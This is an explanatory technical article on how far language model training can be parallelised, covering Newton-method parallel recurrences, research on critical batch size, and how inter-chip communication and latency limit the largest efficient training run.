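Designers of neural networks can limit the size of the matrices so that disturbances always fade, and many already do something similar because networks whose states explode are hard to train. This would not help someone who wants to simulate the weather, because the chaos is part of what they need to simulate.

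### Nonlinear language models in 2025 and 2026

Danieli and colleagues at Apple applied the Newton method to large language models. They adapted the GRU and the LSTM, another classic recurrent network, and trained versions with up to 7 billion parameters. Three rounds were enough at every stage of training they checked. To achieve this, they used diagonal matrices to act on the state and limited the size of the entries. The approximation of quasi-DEER then becomes exact for the GRU, but the model is weaker because the numbers in the state no longer influence one another within the recurrence. Ordinary layers between the recurrent ones must mix them instead.

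The table compares these networks with a Transformer and Mamba2 by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 9 means the model's predictions are as good as a guess among nine equally likely options, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity, about 400 million parameters | Perplexity, about 7 billion parameters | Time per training step, about 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
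| Mamba2 | 16.49 | 8.62 | – |
| Adapted LSTM | 18.40 | 9.16 | 715 ms |
| Adapted GRU | 18.56 | 9.19 | 613 ms |
| Transformer | 17.00 | 9.55 | 520 ms |

The nonlinear networks did worse than the Transformer at the smaller model size and better at the larger one, but Mamba2, which has a linear recurrence, did best at both. Each training step of the adapted GRU took 18% longer than the Transformer's. All of these runs used passages of 2,048 tokens, which is short enough that attention still takes little compute, so the recurrent networks should compare better with the Transformer on longer passages.

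Danieli and colleagues also report a speedup of up to 665 times over a naive serial program. Mishra and colleagues argue that a well-written serial program may beat the Newton method. They object that full Jacobians take too much memory, that diagonal matrices lose much of the expressive power that makes nonlinear networks attractive, and that nobody knows in advance how many rounds a new design will need.

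The M²RNN network runs its nonlinear recurrence one step at a time. It arranges the state as a matrix, so each step is a small matrix multiplication that suits the GPU's matrix circuits, and it processes many texts and many independent slices of the state in parallel. In a 7-billion-parameter model that also used attention, M²RNN layers lowered perplexity by 0.4 to 0.5 compared with linear recurrent layers. Replacing just one linear layer with an M²RNN layer gave similar gains in accuracy. Training speed stayed within 6% of the original because, as Amdahl's law predicts, a small serial part slows the whole only slightly.

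Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) made a similar choice in *Switching Linear Attention*. They describe how to apply Newton's method to their nonlinear recurrence chunk by chunk, which would avoid storing every state, but they ran their experiments with a fast serial program. Newton's method has worked at 7 billion parameters, but even researchers who helped develop it do not always find it the most practical option.

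Farsang, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *Riccati State Space Models*, looked for nonlinear steps that merge exactly. They let each number in the state change by a formula of the form

x → (ax + b)/(cx + d)

Two such steps combine into one formula of the same form, and a program can find its four coefficients by multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices. One scan is therefore enough, without guesses or repeated rounds. The network ran in 22% to 33% less time than a similar one that used Newton rounds. Its accuracy was within about two percentage points of the other network's on five of six classification tests, but on the sixth, which had the longest sequences, it scored 83.9% against 90.6%.

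This formula is near the limit of what exact merging can handle. In 1975, as Gonzalez recounts, Hyafil and Kung showed that parallel processors cannot in general do much to speed up recurrences built from ratios of polynomials of degree higher than one. The Newton method is consistent with this result because it is fast only for predictable recurrences.

### What each method costs

The next table gives the computation needed to connect the positions of a text in one layer, ignoring constant factors. T is the length of the text, D is the size of the state, and K is the number of Newton rounds.

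| Method | Work | Growth of depth with length | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial recurrence | T × D² | T | Leaves much of the chip idle |
| Attention | T² × D | log T | Expensive on long texts |
| Linear recurrence with diagonal matrices | T × D | log T | Less expressive |
| Newton's method | K × T × D³ | K × log T | Needs memory of T × D² |
| Newton's method with diagonal matrices | K × T × D | K × log T | More rounds, or a less expressive model |

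Researchers reduced the depth in the first row by changing the algorithm and, in most cases, the model as well. Adding processors alone would not have reduced it. In principle, Newton's method doesn't require changing the model, because it computes the same states as the serial recurrence, but Danieli and colleagues still had to simplify their networks to make it practical. All of these methods reduce the depth only within a single gradient step.

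## How far larger batches can replace training steps

Gradient steps have to run one after another, and the number of steps in a run is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size. A developer who doubles the batch size can use twice as many chips for each step and halve the number of steps, as long as the model still learns as much from each token. This holds for small batches, but the model learns less from each token in very large ones, so adding chips can't reduce the number of steps below a certain minimum. Each step also takes some minimum time, partly because of communication delays between chips, so the whole run has a minimum length.

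### Why averaging helps and then stops helping

The gradient from a batch is an estimate, because another batch of text would have given a somewhat different one. Suppose the true slope of the loss for one parameter is 1, but the slopes from single examples scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10. A single example then gives a slope with the wrong sign almost half the time. The standard deviation of a batch's average slope is 10 divided by the square root of the number of examples, so it is 1 for a batch of 100 and 0.1 for a batch of 10,000.

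A more accurate gradient is useful because the program can safely move the parameters further. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much further. For a single parameter, let g be the true slope, σ the standard deviation of the slopes from single examples, B the batch size, and h the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes as the parameter moves. If the program moves the parameter by ε times the estimated slope, the expected change in the loss is

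−εg² + ½εεh(g² + σ²/B)

The first term is the gain from going downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, and noise adds to it because the program also moves partly at random. With the best choice of ε, the loss falls by

(largest possible fall) / (1 + (σ²/g²)/B)

The ratio σ²/g² is called the gradient noise scale, and in the example it is 100. For a whole network, the simplest version is the sum of the variances of the gradient's components divided by the squared length of the gradient.

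| Batch size | Progress per step, share of the maximum | Progress per example, share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 10 | 9% | 91% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1% |

Increasing the batch from 1 example to 10 makes each training step about nine times as useful. Increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 also takes ten times the arithmetic, but makes each step only 9% more useful, because the average slope over 1,000 examples is already close to the true slope.

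The noise scale usually rises during training. As the loss falls, the slope gets smaller while the scatter stays about the same, and a tenfold drop in the slope then raises the noise scale a hundredfold. Early on, a language model learns the same things from nearly every passage, such as which words are common. Later it has mostly rarer patterns left to learn, and different passages push its parameters in different directions. McCandlish and colleagues found that the largest efficient batch typically grew tenfold or more over a run.

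### The trade-off between tokens and steps

If noise reduces the progress of each step by a factor of 1 + (noise scale)/B, the run needs that many times more steps. Multiplying the steps by the batch size gives the tokens:

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

tokens = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

S_min is the number of steps that an enormous batch would need to reach a given loss, and D_min is the number of tokens that a tiny batch would need to reach the same loss. The critical batch size, B_crit, is D_min/S_min. In theory, it roughly equals the noise scale averaged over the run. At the critical batch size, the run takes twice the minimum tokens and twice the minimum steps.

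Suppose D_min is 100 billion tokens and the critical batch size is 10 million tokens, which makes S_min 10,000 steps. At the critical batch size, the run takes 200 billion tokens and 20,000 steps. With batches of 40 million tokens, it takes 500 billion tokens and 12,500 steps, which is 2.5 times as much arithmetic for three eighths fewer steps than at the critical size.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on tasks from recognising handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images to at least 10 million game observations, and the noise scale predicted it to within roughly a factor of ten. These predictions are impressive over such a wide range, but too coarse for planning an expensive training run.

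### How the limit grows with the amount of data

In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted the steps that each batch size needed to reach a target loss. They defined the critical batch size as the one that requires 20% more data than an efficient small batch, whereas the original definition uses 100% more. By the formula above, their critical batch size is a fifth of the original one.

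When they trained models of different sizes towards losses set by the same 3 billion tokens, the critical batch size hardly changed. Their fit implies that a model eight times as large could use batches only 20% larger. When they trained one model of 302 million parameters on different amounts of data, it grew almost with the square root of the number of tokens D:

B = 22.91 × D^0.47

For 10^12 training tokens, this gives batches of about 10 million tokens and about 100,000 steps. Matching the loss of a small-batch run takes the extra 20% of data, which raises the total to 120,000 steps. Ten times the data allows batches about three times as large, so the number of steps grows by a factor of 3.4 instead of 10. If the model also grows tenfold, the arithmetic grows 100 times, but the number of steps still grows only 3.4 times. The serial part of training therefore grows much more slowly than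 the total work, which roughly meets the condition for Gustafson's argument. However, a deeper network also makes each step longer.

These numbers are a long extrapolation, since the largest run used to fit the formula had about 25 billion tokens, a fortieth of 10^12. The formula's units are also unclear. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which uses the formula to choose batch sizes for runs of up to 152 billion tokens, counts everything in tokens, as in the example. But Zhang and colleagues' forecasts are only consistent with the formula if D is in millions of tokens and the batch size is in sequences of 512 tokens. In those units, 10^12 tokens would allow batches of about 7.5 million tokens and need about 130,000 steps. The factor of 3.4 is the same in both sets of units.

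In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found nearly the same growth, with an exponent of 0.46, after training about 400 models with up to 3.3 billion parameters. They used different data, longer passages and a different way of adjusting the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. Agreement between such different experiments is good evidence that the amount of data matters more than model size. This contradicts part of the 2018 theory, in which the critical batch size depends on the loss. A larger model reaches a lower loss from the same data, so it should be able to use larger batches, but in both studies it barely could.

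Older experiments with Google's language model BERT provide a check on the size of the limit. BERT trained on about 85 billion tokens, for which Bergsma and colleagues predict a critical batch size of 12 million tokens. The developers of LAMB, an algorithm designed for large batches, raised BERT's batch size from 65,000 tokens to 4 million and cut its training time from three days to 76 minutes. They saw no further speedup when they went from 8 million tokens to 17 million.

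A developer who wants to finish training quickly may do better with a smaller model and more text, because the limit depends on data. With large batches, Bergsma and colleagues got a better combination of loss, arithmetic and time from a model of 266 million parameters trained on 21 billion tokens than from one of 610 million trained on 12 billion. They assumed that the time per step grows in proportion to the size of the model. With enough chips to make steps equally fast for any model, the larger model would have the advantage, since large models trained on little data need the fewest steps.

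### Raising the batch size during a run

If the critical batch size rises during training, any fixed batch size is too large at the start or smaller than necessary later. The usual remedy is batch-size warmup, which means starting with small batches and enlarging them during training. *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models* (Lau, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists several well-known models trained this way. OpenAI raised GPT-3's batch size from 32,000 tokens to 3.2 million early in training. Meta started training the largest Llama 3 model with batches of 4 million tokens, soon doubled that, and used 16 million for most of the run. With about 15 trillion tokens in total, that works out to roughly 1.1 million steps. The formula from Zhang and colleagues would have allowed batches of 27 to 36 million tokens, depending on the units. Meta's batches were well below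 that limit, so its run does not test the formula.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the limit directly at different points in a run. They took saved copies of the OLMo language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at various batch sizes. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses from smaller batches. It began near zero, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 17 million tokens for both models.

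They then used these measurements to train the smaller model again, doubling the batch size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion.

| Batch size, million tokens | Steps saved | Final loss | Error on test answers, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 throughout | – | 2.5486 | 1.000 |
| 4.2, then 8.4, then 16.8 | 43% | 2.5433 | 1.008 |
| 16.8 throughout | 75% | 2.5506 | 1.019 |

Lower is better in the last two columns. Warmup saved 43% of the steps and gave a very slightly better loss than small batches, but the model was slightly worse at predicting the correct answers to test questions. Using the largest batches from the start saved far more steps and raised the loss by only 0.002, which could easily be chance in a comparison of single runs. The results on test questions are somewhat stronger evidence for warmup over a fixed large batch.

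The levelling-off matters more for very long runs. If the critical batch size stops growing at 17 million tokens, then beyond some point, training on ten times as much data will take ten times as many steps, rather than 3.4 times as many. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their curve is compatible with the square-root growth that others found. Their method may also underestimate the critical batch size late in training. At 17 million tokens per batch, their 2-billion-token test lasts only about 120 steps, which gives the model little time to recover from the change in batch size. They acknowledge that a longer test could produce larger estimates.

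### Whether the noise scale is a good guide

Merrill and colleagues also measured the noise scale of the OLMo models and found it was several orders of magnitude below the critical batch size. For the larger model, the two also followed different patterns over time. The theory behind the noise scale assumes that parameters change in direct proportion to the gradient, and the simple version also assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction. Neither assumption holds for language models. Developers mostly train them with Adam, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into parameter changes) that adjusts the size of the change separately for each parameter.

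But Lau and colleagues had some success with a schedule based on noise. Their program compares the gradients that GPUs compute from different shares of the batch, and enlarges the next batch if the gradients differ by more than a threshold. With models of up to 3 billion parameters, it did better than both constant batch sizes and warmup schedules fixed in advance. The two results are compatible because the developer chooses the threshold, so noise can indicate when to enlarge the batch even if it gives the wrong batch size.

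### Whether there is a best batch size

In practice, very small batches often do worse than larger ones, although the 2018 formula implies that smaller batches always need fewer tokens and therefore less arithmetic. When Bergsma and colleagues trained a model of 610 million parameters on 12 billion tokens, batches of about 500,000 tokens gave the lowest loss, 2.563. The loss was 2.579 with batches a quarter of that size and 2.592 with batches four times as large.

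Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, replaces the old formula with one that allows for a best batch size:

loss = E + a/N^α + b/B^β + c/K^γ

N is the number of parameters, B the batch size in tokens and K the number of steps. The other letters are constants fitted to the results of training runs. With a fixed amount of data, D, a larger batch shrinks the third term but enlarges the fourth, because it leaves fewer steps. The best compromise is a batch of 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens. The form of the equation makes this batch size independent of the model's size, so that independence is not a separate finding.

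Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, go further and argue that the old trade-off fails when developers hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only at the end, as is now common. In their experiments, small batches were ahead at first, but larger ones later overtook them. They conclude that every target loss has a best batch size and a minimum one, below which the run never reaches that loss. However, they used the same learning rate for batches of 64,000 tokens and of 7.5 million, whereas the 2018 theory assumes the best learning rate for each. If the learning rate is too high for a small batch, the parameters keep moving at random, which could also explain why the larger batches overtook the small ones. Schaipp's evidence is stronger on this point because it comes from runs that tried several learning rates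 for every batch size.

Some of the disadvantage of small batches may come from other training settings. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted how long past gradients influence Adam's updates, batches as small as 33,000 tokens were about as efficient as batches of 500,000. Bergsma and colleagues did not adjust this setting, and they suspect that this explains part of their result. The question hardly affects how fast a run can go, because a developer with many chips wants large batches.

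The table applies several fits to 10^12 tokens, including an older one from the Chinese company DeepSeek that Schaipp converted to the same form. The step counts include any extra data.

| Fit | What the batch size achieves | Batch size, million tokens | Steps | Growth in steps with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergsma and colleagues | Lowest loss | 2.5 | 400,000 | 4.1 times |
| Schaipp | Lowest loss | 4.1 | 240,000 | 2.7 times |
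| DeepSeek | Lowest loss | 15.5 | 65,000 | 2.1 times |
| Zhang and colleagues, in tokens | Same loss with 20% more data | 10 | 120,000 | 3.4 times |
| Bergsma and colleagues | Same loss with twice the data | 34 | 59,000 | 3.5 times |

The three estimates of the best batch size differ by a factor of six, so none of them is a reliable guide at this scale. However, Schaipp found that using any batch size within a roughly fourfold range around the best one wastes at most 5% of the computation. A developer using the largest batch size in that range would need about half as many steps as one using the best size.

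The newer work also supports warmup, but more for improving the model than for saving steps. Zhou and colleagues raised the batch size from 2 million tokens to 4, 5 and then 6 million, at intervals of 125 billion tokens, and got a lower loss than with a constant 4 million. Over those four intervals, their schedule takes about 12% more steps than the constant batch size.

### Optimisers and the minimum number of steps

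Even with a perfectly accurate gradient, training would take many steps, because the loss curves steeply in some directions and gently in others. A step large enough to make good progress in the gentle directions overshoots in the steep ones. An optimiser that copes better with this uneven curvature lowers S_min, the minimum number of steps. If D_min, the minimum number of tokens, stays about the same, the critical batch size, D_min/S_min, rises.

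Zhang and colleagues found that momentum, which adds part of the previous parameter changes to each new one, made little difference with batches of 64 sequences but helped more each time they doubled the batch size. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each matrix of parameters as a unit and evens out the size of the change across its directions. Schaipp cites 2025 experiments by the company Essential AI in which Muon allowed larger batches than AdamW, the successor to Adam and the usual choice for language models.

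Muon therefore probably raises the limit, but the fits in the table all describe Adam or AdamW, and Schaipp leaves the effect of changing the optimiser to future work. How much Muon helps as the data grows depends on whether it multiplies the critical batch size by a constant or makes it grow faster with the data. If it doubled the usable batch size at every scale, it would halve the number of steps, but ten times the data would still multiply that number by 3.4. The number of steps would stay constant only if the batch size grew in proportion to the data, about twice as fast on a logarithmic scale as in the experiments with Adam.

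## How communication between chips limits a training run

Extra chips shorten a gradient step only if they can share its work, which requires them to exchange results. The speed of this exchange depends on the bandwidth of the links between chips (how much data a link carries per second) and their latency (the delay before data arrives). A developer can increase bandwidth by adding cables, but this doesn't reduce latency.

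The links in a training cluster differ greatly in speed. Inside a server with eight H100s, Nvidia's NVLink carries 450 gigabytes per second in each direction per GPU. InfiniBand, which connects the servers, carries about 50. Developers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic inside the server.

### Data parallelism

In data parallelism, every chip holds a copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch. The chips work independently until the end of the step, when they add up their gradients so that every copy gets the same parameter update. In this operation, called an all-reduce, every chip contributes a list of numbers and ends up with the totals. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) prove in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that each chip has to receive about two numbers for every number in the list, almost regardless of how many chips take part.

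Exchanging 16-bit gradients for a model with 7 billion parameters requires 28 gigabytes of traffic per chip per step, which takes 0.56 seconds over InfiniBand. If the batch is 4 million tokens and each H100 runs at 40% of its peak, the arithmetic takes 6.6 seconds with 64 chips, so the exchange adds little time. With 1,024 chips, the arithmetic takes only 0.41 seconds, less than the exchange. A larger batch would give each chip more arithmetic for the same traffic, but this is worthwhile only up to the critical batch size.

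Memory is the other difficulty. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, about ten times an H100's memory. Lau and colleagues explain that developers therefore divide, or shard, the parameters among the chips. Each chip stores a slice and fetches the rest when a layer needs it, so the chips must communicate for most layers instead of once per training step.

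### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism divides each matrix among several GPUs. Falcon-180B, a language model from 2023, has matrices of 12,288 by 49,152 parameters, and its developers cut each one into eight slices of 12,288 by 6,144. Each GPU in a group of eight multiplied the same tokens by its own slice.

In tensor parallelism, the chips can compute different parts of one matrix multiplication's output. In the next multiplication, every output depends on all of those parts, so each chip can compute only a partial sum. The chips then add their partial sums in an all-reduce, and none can start the next layer until it finishes. This happens after every one or two matrix multiplications, in both the forward and the backward pass. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes this as the most frequent communication of any method, so developers use tensor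 parallelism only over fast links such as NVLink.

Very large runs could split each matrix along both its rows and its columns. Using four times as many chips then halves the data each chip receives but quarters the arithmetic it does, so communication takes up a growing share of the time.

### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a group of consecutive layers. If an 80-layer model is split across 8 chips, the first holds layers 1 to 10, the second holds layers 11 to 20, and so on. Each chip sends the next one only the output of its last layer, typically about ten thousand numbers per token in a large model. This is little enough data for the slower network between servers to carry.

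The drawback is idle time. If the whole batch goes through the pipeline at once, only one stage works at a time and the chips are idle for seven eighths of the step. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches, so the first stage can start on the second microbatch while the second stage handles the first. With N stages and m microbatches, the last stage waits N − 1 turns for its first microbatch and then works for m turns. The backward pass is the same in reverse, so

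idle share = (N − 1) / (N − 1 + m)

In a pipeline with 8 stages and 32 microbatches, each chip is idle for 7/39 of the time, or 18%. With 128 microbatches the idle time falls to 5%, but each microbatch contains fewer tokens, and the chip has to read its parameters from memory again for every microbatch.

A developer can also reduce idle time by giving each chip several separate groups of layers. In the example, the first chip might hold layers 1 to 5 and 41 to 45, so every microbatch passes through the row of chips twice. With i groups per chip, i × m replaces m in the formula. For 32 microbatches, four groups per chip cut the idle share from 18% to 5% but increase traffic between chips about fourfold.

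A newer schedule can remove the idle time completely. In the backward pass, each layer computes one gradient for its inputs, which the previous stage is waiting for, and another for its parameters, which the program does not need until the end of the step. The chips can compute the second gradient when they would otherwise be idle. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, the schedule needs about twice the memory and at least 2N − 1 microbatches, which is 15 for eight stages.

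### Expert parallelism

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several alternative sets of matrices, called experts, and a small routing network chooses one or a few of them for each token. The model can then have many more parameters than it uses for any one token. Expert parallelism puts the experts on different chips. At each layer, the program sends each token's list of numbers to the chip or chips that hold its chosen experts, and merges the results if there is more than one.

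In a mixture-of-experts model, the chips wait for the busiest expert. If 64 experts share the tokens equally, they all finish together, but if one gets twice its share, the other chips are idle about half the time. Each expert also processes only a fraction of the batch, so its matrix multiplications are smaller than in an ordinary model even before the developer divides them further.

### Why large runs combine the methods

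| Method | What it divides | What the chips send | When they wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The batch | Gradients for the parameters | At the end of each step |
| Tensor | Each matrix | Partial results for every token | After every one or two matrix multiplications |
| Pipeline | The sequence of layers | Outputs at each stage boundary | At the start and end of each pass |
| Expert | The experts in a layer | Tokens and their results | At each layer, for the busiest expert |

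Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that there are only four ways to divide the work among chips. Chips can split a single matrix multiplication only along its batch or along the dimensions of its matrix. Otherwise, they must work on different matrices, which belong either to different layers or to different experts in the same layer.

Each method runs into its own limit when used alone. Combining them helps because the total number of chips is the product of the number of ways each method splits the work, while the traffic from each method depends mainly on its own split. Falcon-180B's training run combined 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. If network traffic were the only consideration, the best way to use 16 times as many chips on a very large run would be to double both data and pipeline parallelism and quadruple tensor parallelism.

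### Arithmetic intensity

Data must also move inside each chip, between the memory and the arithmetic units. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs per byte it moves. At 8-bit precision, an H100 can do about 10^15 multiply-adds per second (each counts as two operations) and move 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second to or from its memory. A program must therefore do about 299 multiply-adds per byte to keep the arithmetic units busy.

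Multiplying two square matrices of width d takes d³ multiply-adds. At 8 bits, the chip reads two matrices of d² bytes each and writes a third, so the intensity is d³/3d², or d/3 multiply-adds per byte. This reaches 299 at a width of about 900, and with narrower matrices the arithmetic units wait for data. The threshold width is the same at 16 bits, because the chip does half as many multiply-adds per second and each number takes twice as many bytes.

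Dividing the work among more chips makes each chip's matrices smaller. Multiplying two matrices of width 8,192 has an intensity of about 2,700. If 512 chips share the work by splitting each of the three dimensions into eight, each chip multiplies matrices of width 1,024, which are still large enough that memory doesn't limit its speed. If 4,096 chips split each dimension into sixteen, the width falls to 512 and the intensity to 171, so memory limits the chips to 57% of their peak, even before they exchange anything over the network.

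A matrix multiplication can run slowly if even one dimension is small. A chip that multiplies a microbatch of 64 tokens by a square matrix of width 12,288 does only about 63 multiply-adds per byte of data moved, which limits it to 21% of its peak speed. It would need over 300 tokens at a time to reach that peak, so a developer cannot keep cutting a batch into more microbatches to fill a pipeline.

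### A theoretical model of the largest efficient run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these constraints in a simulation to estimate how large a training run could become before communication slowed it down. Their result is theoretical because an experiment would have required millions of GPUs. For a training run of a given size, the simulation tries the possible ways of dividing the work and searches for the smallest cluster that can finish in three months.

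The analysis assumes servers of eight GPUs, with NVLink inside each server and InfiniBand between servers. The model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of arithmetic. Batch size starts at about 4 million tokens for a run the size of GPT-3's and grows with the sixth root of training compute. Larger models also have more layers. Several assumptions are optimistic: no GPU ever fails, the model's experts share the work equally, and most communication happens while the chips are calculating.

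A model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as many training tokens, and so 100 times as much arithmetic. To finish in the same three months, the developer needs 100 times as many chips. The batch grows only 2.2 times, so each step contains about 22 times as much work, and each chip does about a fifth as much work per step as before. The run also has to fit 4.6 times as many steps into the same period, so the chips have to exchange results more often.

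For training runs on H100s, utilisation stays nearly level up to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, where it falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The paper's summary rounds this to 10^28. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would take more than 6 million H100s for 90 days and cost about $42 billion at $3 an hour.

The older A100 reaches a slightly higher threshold, 3 × 10^28 FLOP, although it is much slower. Epoch AI explains that Nvidia increased the H100's arithmetic speed more than the speed of its memory and network. Under the paper's formula for bandwidth limits, doubling a chip's arithmetic speed without changing its memory or network bandwidth would lower the threshold 16-fold.

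Beyond the threshold, a developer can still train larger models by accepting lower utilisation. Doubling the number of chips typically raises the cluster's total speed by 60% to 70% instead of 100%. Latency eventually limits this approach, because once the chips spend the whole run waiting for messages, adding more of them does not speed up training.

### The latency limit

The limit from latency follows from a short calculation. Each layer in the simplified model contains two matrix multiplications, and a step goes through every layer forwards and backwards, which makes four successive delays per layer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for one matrix multiplication on an A100, however small the matrices. They allow 9 microseconds in total to include the network, so each layer takes at least 36 microseconds per step. The run can finish in time only if

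steps × layers × delay per layer ≤ length of the run

With 100 layers, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on 8.6 × 10^15 tokens, and at 20 tokens per parameter it can have about 430 trillion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so the total is

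6 × (4.3 × 10^14) × (8.6 × 10^15) ≈ 2 × 10^31 FLOP

The paper's summary rounds this down to 10^31. No number of chips can complete a larger run in three months under these assumptions.

Current runs are far from this limit. Training the largest Llama 3 model took roughly 1.1 million steps, which at 3.6 milliseconds each would take just over an hour. The actual run took about two months because each step required so much arithmetic.

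Developers may run out of data before they reach the latency limit. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that they will have between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens for training by 2030, counting text, images, video and audio. The run at the latency limit would need 8.6 quadrillion.

### The assumptions that move the limits

Doubling the batch size doubles the number of tokens the model can process in three months. The model can then have twice as many parameters, so the largest possible run quadruples. Halving the number of layers or doubling the length of the run has the same effect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that this sensitivity makes their latency estimates uncertain by one or two orders of magnitude.

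The next table shows where utilisation starts to fall for H100s under different assumptions, for models without experts.

| Assumption | Training compute at which utilisation falls, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 × 10^28 |
| All latencies ten times lower | 1 × 10^29 |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both hardware improvements | 5 × 10^31 |
| Batch size grows almost with the square root of the data | 3 × 10^30 |
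| Batch size grows with the cube root of training compute | 3 × 10^33 |

Faster links and lower latency help much more together than separately, because if only one improves, the other becomes the bottleneck. A tenfold cut in latency would be difficult. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider it close to the most that current kinds of hardware could achieve, and Epoch AI found that latency had improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of performance since 2017.

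Larger batches require no new hardware, and the evidence for them is now stronger. The figure of 3 × 10^30 comes from Epoch AI, which put an early version of the formula by Zhang, Morwani and colleagues into the model. Experiments by Bergsma and colleagues agree with that formula, so the baseline assumption that batch size grows only with the cube root of the data is probably too pessimistic. The last row uses an older fit from DeepSeek that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph themselves call rather optimistic.

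Merrill and colleagues saw batch size level off at around 17 million tokens, whereas the baseline assumes about 27 million for a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP. If batches could not grow beyond 17 million, the threshold would instead fall to roughly 10^28 FLOP. All of these estimates extrapolate from runs thousands of times smaller, so the experiments on batch size leave the threshold uncertain by at least two orders of magnitude.

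Much less evidence exists on wider and shallower models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used the models in one well-known study to infer how depth grows with model size, but that study had not tested whether its choice of depth was the best one. If a developer could keep the number of layers constant and add parameters only by widening the matrices, both limits would be much higher. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much accuracy would be lost.

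The rule of 20 tokens per parameter, by contrast, makes the estimated limit too high. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 37 tokens per parameter, and developers often use even more because smaller models are cheaper to run. At 37 tokens per parameter, the latency limit falls from about 2.2 × 10^31 FLOP to 1.2 × 10^31, because the maximum number of tokens stays the same but the model is smaller.

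Developers could also train for longer than three months. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. A nine-month run would raise both the threshold and the latency limit about ninefold.

### Whether the slowdown has appeared

The largest known training runs are still too small to test the prediction. According to Epoch AI, the largest until recently was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database, reported in December 2026 that the highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so a larger run may exist, but it would have to be over 20 times larger than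 GPT-6 Astra's to reach the baseline threshold for H100s.

In 2024, Epoch AI expected training runs to reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in around three years, but its own figures imply a slightly later date. The largest known run at the time was about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a 400-fold increase takes about four years at a growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year, which leads to 2028. At the same rate, reaching that level from GPT-6 Astra's would take another two years, which also leads to 2028.

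Clusters have already grown a great deal since 2024, when Meta used around 16,000 GPUs for its 405-billion-parameter model. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI's Aidan Clark called GPT-6 Astra the company's largest training run. Clark said that pretraining, the main stage of training on general data, used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate data centre in Texas, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经.

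If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's B200, the estimated arithmetic would have taken about 44 days at the chips' 16-bit peak, 87 days at 50% utilisation, or 145 days at 30%. Working out how well the GPUs worked together would therefore require the type of chip and the length of the run, as well as the number of GPUs.

Meta's run trained 405 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. In 60 days, 16,000 H100s could perform about 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP at their 16-bit peak, so utilisation was about 44%, though this estimate is rough because the run's length was given as "around 2 months". A run of this size is far below the predicted threshold, so the limits in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model explain little of the gap between 44% and 100%. Some of the rest comes from effects the model leaves out, such as failed GPUs and the parts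 of a Transformer that are not large matrix multiplications.

Published estimates of training compute would probably not reveal a slowdown if one had begun. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that when developers disclose too little to count the operations directly, Epoch AI often estimates compute from the hardware and training time. This method assumes a level of utilisation, so its estimates can't be used to measure utilisation. Even the estimates that Epoch AI calls "confident" may be three times too high or too low. A drop in utilisation from 40% to 32%, which would meet the paper's definition of a slowdown, would fall within that margin of error.

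### Larger racks and several data centres

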